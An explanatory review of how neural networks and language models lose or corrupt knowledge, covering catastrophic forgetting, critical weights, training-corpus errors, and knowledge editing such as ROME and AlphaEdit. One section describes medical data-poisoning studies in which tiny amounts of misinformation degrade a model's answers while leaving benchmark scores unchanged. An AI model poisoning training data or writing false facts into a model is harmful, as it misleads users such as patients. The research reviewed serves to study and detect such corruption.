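The shared connections that make a network robust also make its memories easy to overwrite. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a network 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they taught it 17 facts involving two. It learned these, but its answers to the first set got worse after a single pass through the second and soon became useless. At first, its answers got worse even for 2 + 1, which was in both sets.

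McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network a task from an experiment on human memory in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cues with new words. People remembered about half of the first list, while the network forgot essentially all of it. According to Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in a range of other networks.

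All the addition facts were true. So a network can suffer broad impairment without any content error.

A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.5. For the first item, the inputs are (1, 1) and the output should be 1, which it is. For the second, the inputs are (1, 0) and the output should be 0, but it is 0.5. Training on the second item alone reduces w₁ to 0, which lowers the output for the first item to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would be correct for both items, but training on the second item alone never reaches them because its second input is 0, which leaves w₂ unchanged. If training alternates between the two items, each round halves the remaining error and the weights approach (0, 1).

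### Two memories in one brain

Alternating old and new items works if the old ones are still available. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the brain solves the problem with two memories. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then repeatedly reactivates it in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Connections in the neocortex change a little each time, so old knowledge has time to mix with new. The theory explains why damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions disrupts recent memories but spares old ones.

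In one simulation, a network that already knew about several birds and fish learned about penguins, which are birds but swim and don't fly. When it studied only penguins, it learned quickly but forgot much of what it knew about the other animals. When it studied penguins mixed in with the other animals, it learned more slowly but forgot little.

The hippocampus has to avoid the same interference while learning fast. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that far fewer of its cells fire at once, which reduces the overlap between memories. Two memories that each use a random 300 out of 1,000 cells share about 90, while two that each use 10 usually share none. This limits damage by keeping memories apart rather than spreading them over as many cells as possible.

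Slow learning also gives the neocortex some protection from a false experience. If each exposure moves a connection 1% of the way to a new value, a single false experience barely changes it. But a hundred reactivations of that experience move the connection 63% of the way, and the theory doesn't restrict reactivation to true memories.

The theory has changed since 1995. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues found in 2007 that rats that already knew where to find several flavours of food in an arena could learn new flavours and places in one trial. Two days later, the rats no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory, accepting that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already holds. The neocortex might therefore learn a plausible falsehood faster than a surprising truth. Kumaran and colleagues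 also propose that the hippocampus can reactivate important experiences more often than their original frequency would predict.

Engineers use the same remedy. Kumaran told R&D World that the theory had inspired part of a network that learned to play computer games such as Space Invaders. The program stored recent episodes of play and replayed them mixed together, so that no single run would dominate what it learned. The general problem persisted, though. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning without forgetting.

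### Language models with parts missing

Language models have far more connections than these early networks and can work without many of them. Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues found in 2023 that they could remove 30–50% of a model's weights, starting with the smallest, before performance collapsed. Removing larger pieces does harm sooner. Researchers usually measure the harm by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 13 means the model predicts text as well as if it were choosing evenly among 13 possible continuations. In *PIP* (2025), removing an eighth of OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, raised its perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6, and removing just under a third raised it to 35.3.

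Some parts of a model also seem to compensate when researchers remove others. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one was removed, another made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same in smaller components of Pythia-1B, but the repair was imperfect. Both results concern older models, and neither settled whether the model was reacting to the damage.

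Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it isn't. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for 53–57% of the difference between the answers. Instead of simply deleting these core units, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through zero to its reverse (λ = −1). Within that range, the contribution E of a later component was roughly a straight line:

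$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda$$

If the slope γ is negative, the component opposes the core, and this opposition shrinks as the core weakens. Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The apparent repair is therefore a reduction in opposition that was already present, and it can happen without the model detecting that anything is missing.

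The formula may also explain why backup components are hard to find in advance. In an intact model, a component contributes a + γ, which can be close to zero even if γ is large, so the component looks irrelevant until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that measurements on intact models can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant components. Its search method instead measures which components become more important after others are removed. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, so their explanation may not cover every case of compensation.

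When one component of a model makes up for a missing one, it helps preserve the answer the model would have given anyway, even if that answer is wrong. If a model has learned that the capital of France is Berlin, this compensation will tend to preserve "Berlin".

### A few parts that nothing can replace

Random damage gives a misleading picture of how robust these models are. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal would ruin a model. In 21 models with up to 72 billion weights, they needed between 3 and 45 units. They tried every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B:

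| Critical units removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | About 1.6 million |

Engineers worry that redundancy can mask damage, because spares compensate so well that nobody notices how few are left. Qin and colleagues found a similar danger in a model with 70 billion weights when they asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with the first of three critical units removed, 0.46 with two removed and 0.000005 with all three removed. Removing up to 1,000 random units from the same model raised perplexity only gradually.

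An error in a single weight can sometimes disable a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting one of Mistral-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero reduced its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Four other models also broke down after losing two to six weights that earlier research had identified. In five more models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights and found no effect. Size is therefore a poor guide to importance, but those models may have critical weights elsewhere.

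The number of critical units can differ greatly between similar systems. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compared two 2023 models that handle both images and text. Disabling five units was enough to ruin one model, while the other took at least 1,200. The language models in the other studies are also older and much smaller than today's leading systems, so these numbers may not apply to those systems.

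These critical parts affect everything a model does, so damaging them is very different from storing a false fact. Three models with about 70 billion weights each scored zero on all seven of Qin and colleagues' tests, from mathematics to following instructions, after losing 3 to 7 units each.

Training can do similar damage if it changes only these sensitive weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on correct answers to science questions but let only 4,096 weights change. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3% when these were the super weights, but rose to 64.2% when they were random weights from the same layers. That comparison comes from a single run. Anyone editing a fact into a model therefore has to consider which weights the edit changes as well as whether the fact is true.

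## What does a language model learn from a corpus that contains errors?

A language model learns from a corpus, a large body of text mostly from the web, in which different documents often answer the same question differently. Models still usually answer ordinary questions correctly. The simplest explanation is that the correct answer appears more often in the corpus than any single wrong answer.

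Suppose 100 documents give the year a bridge opened, and only 40 have the right year, 1931. If the 60 mistakes are spread evenly over 30 other years, each wrong year appears twice, so a model that reproduces these frequencies and answers with the most probable year will be right. If the 60 mistakes instead have a common cause, because every one was copied from the same misprint, 1913, the same model will answer 1913 and be wrong.

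### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Neural networks can tolerate a very large number of scattered errors, as Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained image classifiers, networks that learn from labelled examples to name what is in a picture. One dataset contained handwritten digits, which have ten possible labels. For each correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with random labels, about a tenth of which are right by chance. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels for a given digit are right, and each of the nine wrong labels appears about 10 times. Despite this narrow lead for the right label, the best network still identified 91% of new digits correctly.

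A network can learn from data with many random labels because those labels push the weights in different directions and mostly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way. The network still needs enough correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also made the errors favour some wrong labels over others. Accuracy hardly changed as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one, and fell only when the most frequent wrong label was about as common.

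Every correctly labelled 7 helps an image classifier recognise sevens in general, so thousands of other images can make up for one wrong label. A language model learning the year the bridge opened lacks this advantage, because it can infer very little about that year from the opening years of other bridges.

### Each problem once right and once wrong

If the truth and the errors are equally common, a model cannot use frequency to tell them apart. Krestnikov (2026) tested this case in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. In the main experiment, small language models learned from 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

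One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In a corpus with random errors, the wrong solution had a mistake in some step and ended in, for example, 2x + 11. In a corpus with coherent errors, every wrong solution to that type of problem followed the same false rule. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the answer is 2x + 5.

The usual test compares the probability a model gives to the right answer with the probability it gives to one wrong answer, and this inflates the result. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions are right, but can't tell which of 12 possible mistakes goes with a problem. It gives the right answer 50% and each mistake about 4%. The right answer beats any single mistake by 12 to 1, although the model gives just as much probability to error as to truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with every wrong answer that the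 program generating the errors could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many possible errors there are, so a score of 50% indicates no preference. The table gives the results by number of parameters.

| Parameters | Random errors: how often the right answer beats one error | Random errors: share against that one error | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Coherent errors: share, answers of equal length |
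|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer, nine points above the null. A comparison with a single error would have put the advantage at 27.6 or 37.4 points, three or four times as large. On a second corpus with a different design, the share was almost the same, 59.4%.

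Small models assign some probability to wrong answers that appear nowhere in their corpus, so their low scores don't show a preference for falsehood. In a related test on a corpus without errors, the smallest model assigned the right answer a probability of only 64.1%, while the largest assigned it 99.7%.

When the errors were coherent, no model favoured the truth, whatever its size, and the same was true in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on a half-altered corpus gave the original paragraph the higher probability only 45.9–48.7% of the time. In mathematics corpora where the false rule was more common than the true one, the smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

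Random errors split probability among different wrong answers, which complicates measuring a model's preference for truth but helps the model answer correctly. When the 12-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions to 500 new problems, those trained on the random-error corpus got 46.7% right and those trained on the coherent-error corpus got 31.7%, even though neither group had favoured the truth by the stricter measure. When mistakes are scattered, the right answer can be the most probable single answer, as with the bridge years, even if the model has no preference for truth.

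### Do models favour the truth because it is easier to compress?

Splitting can't explain the nine points, because the stricter measure removes its effect. Krestnikov started from an explanation based on compression. Predictable text takes little space to store, so training a model to predict text resembles training it to compress text. All the correct solutions follow from a few rules of algebra, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If training favours whatever takes less space, it should favour truth over random errors, but not over a false rule that is just as short.

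The explanation also implies that a false system should do worse the more space it takes to store. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

The first test used several false rules for each type of problem and chose among them at random. The right answer won 47% of the comparisons with a single error when there was one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. An earlier version of the paper used this jump as its main evidence for the compression explanation. But the right answer's share against all possible errors didn't rise. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

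The second test used one fixed rule, which added a number from a table to the first product in a problem. Longer tables take more space to store:

| Entries in the table | Share against the one error in the corpus | Share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

These figures are for models with 86 million parameters. Again, only the inflated measure rises.

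The first row is also an exception to the results for coherent errors. A table with one entry adds the same number every time, which makes it a very simple and perfectly consistent false rule, yet the right answer still got 55.6%, and 62.6% in the smallest models. Splitting can't be the reason, because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. Unlike the other coherent rules, this one changes one multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation of why that should matter.

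### Errors a model can predict

Another experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed but varied how they were assigned to problems. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems they hadn't seen. In the "one digit" corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error. For example, the rule might add 3 to the product if the digit is 7 and subtract 2 if it is 4.

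| How the corpus chose the error | Share for the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a fixed rule that the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The rules in the second and last rows were equally fixed, but the models never learned the one in the second row, so its errors were effectively random to them. The right answer lost its advantage only when the models could predict the errors.

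The shares below 50% don't prove that the models preferred the false system. In models with 474 million parameters, the right answer still had about 65% of the probability against the particular error the corpus had used. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models trained on the one-digit corpus may just have been less confident in the arithmetic.

All these results come from one author's preprint, and nearly all from artificial mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than 3 billion parameters. The advantage of truth over random errors didn't grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design scored only 51.2%, so the effect may depend on the architecture. The finding that models don't prefer truth to most coherent errors is better supported than the nine-point advantage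 over random ones, because it held at every size and in both mathematics and prose.

### Popular mistakes

Real text contains many coherent errors, because people copy each other's mistakes. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. Nothing in particular happens, but many people say it causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the popular answers more thoroughly.

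A model that already knows a fact can also unlearn it from later text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages replaced the truth with one particular falsehood, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the passages were false, 27–33% of the time when 50% were false, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more were false.

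So fewer than half the answers were false even when half the passages were, probably because the models had learned the true answers in their original training. The changes also tended to be abrupt. A model could steadily prefer the true answer through much of the later training and then quickly switch to the false one, so a check partway through might have found nothing wrong.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks miss

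A tiny proportion of false text in a training corpus can affect a model's answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a corpus's tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus made more medical errors than models trained on the original, but scored just as well on standard medical benchmarks.

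NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. "Significantly" here means statistically significant, not necessarily large. In a summary for the medical site JournalFeed, Carew puts the increase in inaccurate answers at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038, which means that a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if the misinformation had no effect.

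Other researchers have also found that models can keep their benchmark scores despite learning factual errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice kept their scores on three sets of medical questions. Yifeng Peng, Zhizheng Wu and Chen Chen studied factual corruption more generally in *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (2025), which Tian and Rizoiu cite as evidence that such corruption can leave scores on broad benchmarks largely unchanged.

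Broad benchmarks miss these errors partly because few of their questions depend on them. A false fact that causes ten wrong answers on MMLU's 14,042 questions lowers the score by 0.07 points. In Tian and Rizoiu's comparison of training on false and true statements about capitals, the margin of error was about 0.55 points either way, equivalent to about 77 answers. An unchanged score is good evidence that a model isn't broadly impaired, but almost no evidence that its individual facts are right.

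The models that learned false capitals lost 12.0 points on MMLU's "Global Facts" questions and 0.6 points on college medicine, while those that learned a falsehood about the spleen lost 2.0 and 9.2 points, respectively. This is roughly what one would expect if each falsehood did the most damage near its own subject. But these losses are measured against the original model, not the matched controls, and "Global Facts" has only 100 questions.

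Churina and colleagues did find a broader decline. Their models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell sharply after further training on false passages, and much less after further training without falsehoods. Scores on TruthfulQA and a test of helpful and harmless answers mostly stayed level, and the largest model's score on a formal logic test rose. Training on false facts is unlikely to improve a model's logic, so some of these changes may come from how the models wrote their answers. After long training on the false passages, some models began to repeat themselves when asked to justify an answer, which suggests a more general breakdown than getting 52 facts wrong.

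Training on enough false answers lowers scores on some benchmarks. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) describes 13-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on instruction datasets in which anywhere from none to all of the answers were corrupted. MMLU scores fell steadily as the proportion of corrupted answers rose, while scores on two commonsense tests fell only slightly and programming scores hardly changed. A model trained only on wrong answers can learn to answer wrongly in general as well as learn particular false facts, and the drop in MMLU scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

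For medical models, Alber and colleagues propose checking each generated statement against a knowledge graph of established medical relationships. This can catch a false statement even when nobody knows which training documents were wrong, but only if the graph records the relevant relationship correctly.

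## What does overwriting one fact in a model's weights do to the rest?

A false fact in a training corpus changes a model through many small adjustments, mixed in with those from everything else the model is learning. Knowledge editing is a cleaner test because researchers can calculate a weight change that replaces one chosen fact, then look for damage elsewhere. Much of the research uses Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

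"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" looked for which weights to change by giving GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The experiment scrambled the model's representation of the name, which usually made the model lose the answer, and then restored the original internal states one at a time. Restoring a middle layer's state at the last token of the name did much to recover "Seattle". The feed-forward modules, pairs of weight matrices that process each token separately, contributed most there.

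### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME treats the second matrix in one of these modules, W, as a store of facts. A key k is the list of numbers that reaches W when the model reads the name of a subject. The product Wk is the value v, another list of numbers, which later layers use to compute the subject's properties. If the existing keys are the columns of a matrix K and their values are the columns of V, then WK roughly equals V.

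To insert a new fact with key k\* and value v\*, ROME looks for new weights Ŵ that store it exactly and disturb the existing pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise}\ \ \|\hat W K - V\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The expression in double bars, squared, is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The solution is

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},\qquad C=KK^{\top}$$

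Here ⊤ turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, a matrix that records how the entries of the keys vary together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number, and the numerator is a column times a row, so the change is a "rank one" matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row.

Multiplying this change by the key k of some other fact gives the side effect on that fact:

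$$\text{shift in its value}=(v_*-Wk_*)\times\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. Suppose keys have only two entries, C is the identity matrix (which leaves every key unchanged), and the edited key is (1, 0). A fact with the key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key, so its value stays the same. A fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% of the change made to the edited fact.

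These formulas don't depend on whether the new fact is true. The size of the change depends on v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the value the researcher wants and the one the model already has. This makes a matched control hard to build, because editing in a true fact that the model already stores would change almost nothing. Tian and Rizoiu, by contrast, could train a second model on the true capitals.

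Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each specify a false fact to write into the model. They made each edit separately, starting from the original model. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer almost every time on the original prompt and in 96.4% of rewordings. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same false facts reduced that figure to 40.4%.

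### One edit that disables a model

A few edits did far more damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes using ROME to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, the true statement that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model produced gibberish and scored about as well as guessing on three standard tests.

They then tried four editing methods on GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7b. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68. With single edits from CounterFact, only ROME caused collapses, with 77 in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b. Each count is less than 0.4% of the dataset, so an average over all edits could easily hide the collapses.

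The usual locality test could also miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It passed the test even though it raised the model's perplexity from 68 to 6,275. Another edit failed the test but left perplexity unchanged.

Two groups traced the collapses to ROME's released code. The formula uses one key throughout, averaged over many short random texts ending in the subject's name. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that the code used this averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. The denominator works like a squared length and stays safely above zero when both keys in it are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, and dividing by it then changes the weights enormously.

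In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that the denominator in GPT-J averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. Nearly all the edits that caused collapse in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, as in the "Twitter" example. These models represent the first token of a text very differently from later ones, so the bare key differed greatly from the averaged one. Llama2-7b avoids this problem because it puts a special marker before every text. Its 21 collapses involved names ending in a full stop, which Yang and colleagues did not explain.

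Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapses. For the edits that had disabled GPT-J, the highest perplexity fell from 25,909 to 51.8, close to the original model's 49.0. But only 31% of those edits took effect, and only 5% of the corresponding edits in GPT-2 XL did. Putting random text in front of the question raised both figures to 100%, though the models gave the new answer to no more than a third of rewordings of the question.

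The repair didn't remove the slower damage from many edits in a row. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J with the corrected code. The model didn't collapse, and it recalled 97.9% of the edits. But its score on neighbouring facts was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when they made the same edits, each to a fresh copy.

### Bending a ring of facts

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for damage that isn't caused by faulty code. They trained a small two-layer model on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three separate rings, each with its own order. For each ring, the model learned which entity lies one to four steps away in either direction. It recalled 94–99% of these facts, and its internal representations of the entities also formed a ring.

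Suppose that entity 6 comes next after entity 5. An edit of distance 1 replaces 6 with 7, and an edit of distance 4 replaces it with 10. Nishi and colleagues also made corrective edits, which replaced facts the model had learned wrongly with the true ones. After each edit they measured the model's recall of other facts:

| Edit | Average change in recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True correction | about −22 |
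| False, distance 1 | about −2 |
| False, distance 2 | about −67 |
| False, distance 3 or 4 | about −76 |

They measured the distortion of the ring by

$$R=\frac{\|D_{\text{edited}}-D_{\text{original}}\|}{\|D_{\text{original}}\|}$$

where D is a table of the distances between the model's representations of every pair of entities. R was about 12 times as large for false edits of distance 2 as for those of distance 1. Among the corrective edits, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. On this account, an edit pulls one entity towards a distant place on the ring, and the weights that represent that entity also represent the others, so the whole ring bends.

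The true corrections did about ten times as much damage as the smallest false edits, so an edit can damage a model even when it is true. The comparison is confounded, because the corrections may have involved longer distances and they applied to facts on which the model was already unreliable. Among the false edits, which were all equally false, the damage rose from slight to severe as the distance grew. The ring also became more distorted, which Nishi and colleagues consider compelling evidence, though not formal proof, that the distortion causes the damage.

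They then edited 36 false facts about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B. January plus eight months is September, and the edits changed this to August, July or June. The larger the shift, the more the model's ring of months bent and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. They conclude that their explanation can extend to larger models trained on ordinary text. But a larger shift may also require larger changes to the weights, which could damage reasoning in other ways and bend the ring as a side effect.

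### Changes that ought to spread

Some other facts ought to change after an edit. Suppose that a researcher edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris:

| Question | Consistent answer after the edit | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | France | "The United States": the edit has not spread far enough |
| How tall is the Space Needle? | The same as before | A new height: the edit has spread too far |
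| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle | "Paris": the edit has spread too far |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls the other changes an edit should cause "ripple effects" and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The leading editing methods often failed to produce these changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine the edited fact with another one, and that performance falls further as the number of steps increases.

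Both failures make sense if edits spread by similarity rather than by logic. In ROME's formula, an edit's side effect on another fact depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap, and each key represents a fact's subject. "The Space Needle is in Paris" and "Seattle's best-known landmark is the Space Needle" have different subjects, so changing one needn't change the other, and Meng and colleagues note that a full correction would take two edits. The model may also start placing an unrelated building in Paris if that building's key is similar to the Space Needle's. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations, and *ChainEdit* (2025) cites research in which facts with similar representations were more likely to change by accident.

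When an edit fails to spread, a false fact does less damage because fewer of the tasks that depend on it go wrong, but a correction is defective because the model recalls the new fact and keeps reasoning from the old one. Either way, the model ends up with conflicting facts. It is also often unclear which other facts an edit should change. In an example from Nishi and colleagues, an edit makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan, and it isn't clear whether the model should then also believe that Miller played for the Chicago Bulls.

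### Steering edits away from what the model knows

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent unwanted spread by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculated a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. An edit then adds ΔP to the weights instead of an unrestricted change Δ, so

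$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the value of every fact on the list stays the same. AlphaEdit chooses Δ by minimising

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The first term stores the new facts, with keys K₁ and values V₁. The second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are K_p.

The two-entry keys from before show both how this works and what it leaves exposed. This version leaves out the term that keeps the change small:

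| Fact | Key | Shift from a ROME edit | Shift from a projected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| On the protected list | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% |
| Not on the list | (0, 1) | 0% | −75% |

The projected edit spares the protected fact but disturbs one that ROME would have left alone. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so such collisions are much easier to avoid, but the guarantee still covers only the listed facts. It is also approximate, because real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, and Fang and colleagues treat the barely used directions as free.

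After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers. But the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% even with AlphaEdit, and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

### Hundreds or thousands of edits

A handful of successive edits seems to do little harm. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first edited fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. Longer sequences do much more harm. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested up to 100 medical edits, and accuracy was close to zero after 50–100 edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Accuracy held up best with AlphaEdit, at a moderate level.

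*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of the original results and then extended the tests to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Long sequences of edits also reduced the models' general ability and disrupted their refusals of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer models, whose designs don't always fit the method's assumptions.

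Models that handle both images and text do no better. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits, and by 250 edits it was almost zero with two fine-tuning methods on both versions of Qwen3-VL. With these methods, the smaller version did considerably better on recent edits than on early ones, which suggests it was forgetting the early ones. With another method, WISE, it did equally badly on both, so the edits were probably interfering with each other.

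The standard tests can miss severe damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B. He then asked it about facts he hadn't edited, supplying a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each:

| Editing method | MMLU score | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
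| None | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.75% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 2.9% |

AlphaEdit reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, although every edit registered as a success and the locality scores looked normal. The gentle version of LoRA didn't change the MMLU score, but it made the model worse at deciding which document to believe. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on that ability, so the size of the change can't explain the decline. The gentle edits also raised perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0. The study is a single-author preprint, and on a second model the size of the effect varied threefold when only the order of the edits changed.

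### Would true edits do the same?

Anand's random changes don't teach the model any facts, so they can't show whether damage comes from the inserted facts being false or from inserting facts at all. A second dataset, zsRE, allows a rough comparison because Meng and colleagues describe its records as factual statements, whereas CounterFact's are deliberately false. With zsRE, the damage to the model's judgement of documents was about 70% as large as with CounterFact, but Anand could test only 66 facts.

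Fang and colleagues also used both datasets. After 2,000 successive zsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama 3's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 31.9% to 18.5%, so inserting factual statements can also do broad damage. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 30.4% under the same procedure. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3's accuracy held at 32.6%. AlphaEdit's loss of more than 20 points on CounterFact doesn't show that false edits do more damage, because the two datasets test different questions. CounterFact tests close neighbours of the edited fact, where spillover is most likely, while zsRE draws its unrelated questions from a much wider range.

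False edits can also be nearly harmless. Yang and colleagues used ROME to make 107 ordinary CounterFact edits in a row to Llama2-7b, and the model's perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 37.5. The 107 edits that had caused collapses in their earlier tests were also false, but they raised it to about 10¹¹.

A better experiment would use facts the model doesn't know, such as the birthplaces of obscure people. It would teach one copy of the model the true answers and another copy false ones that require equally large changes to the weights. None of these studies did that. Their results suggest that most of the damage comes from how the edits change the weights, but they don't rule out a smaller effect from the edits being false.

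## How far does a false fact learned from documents reach?

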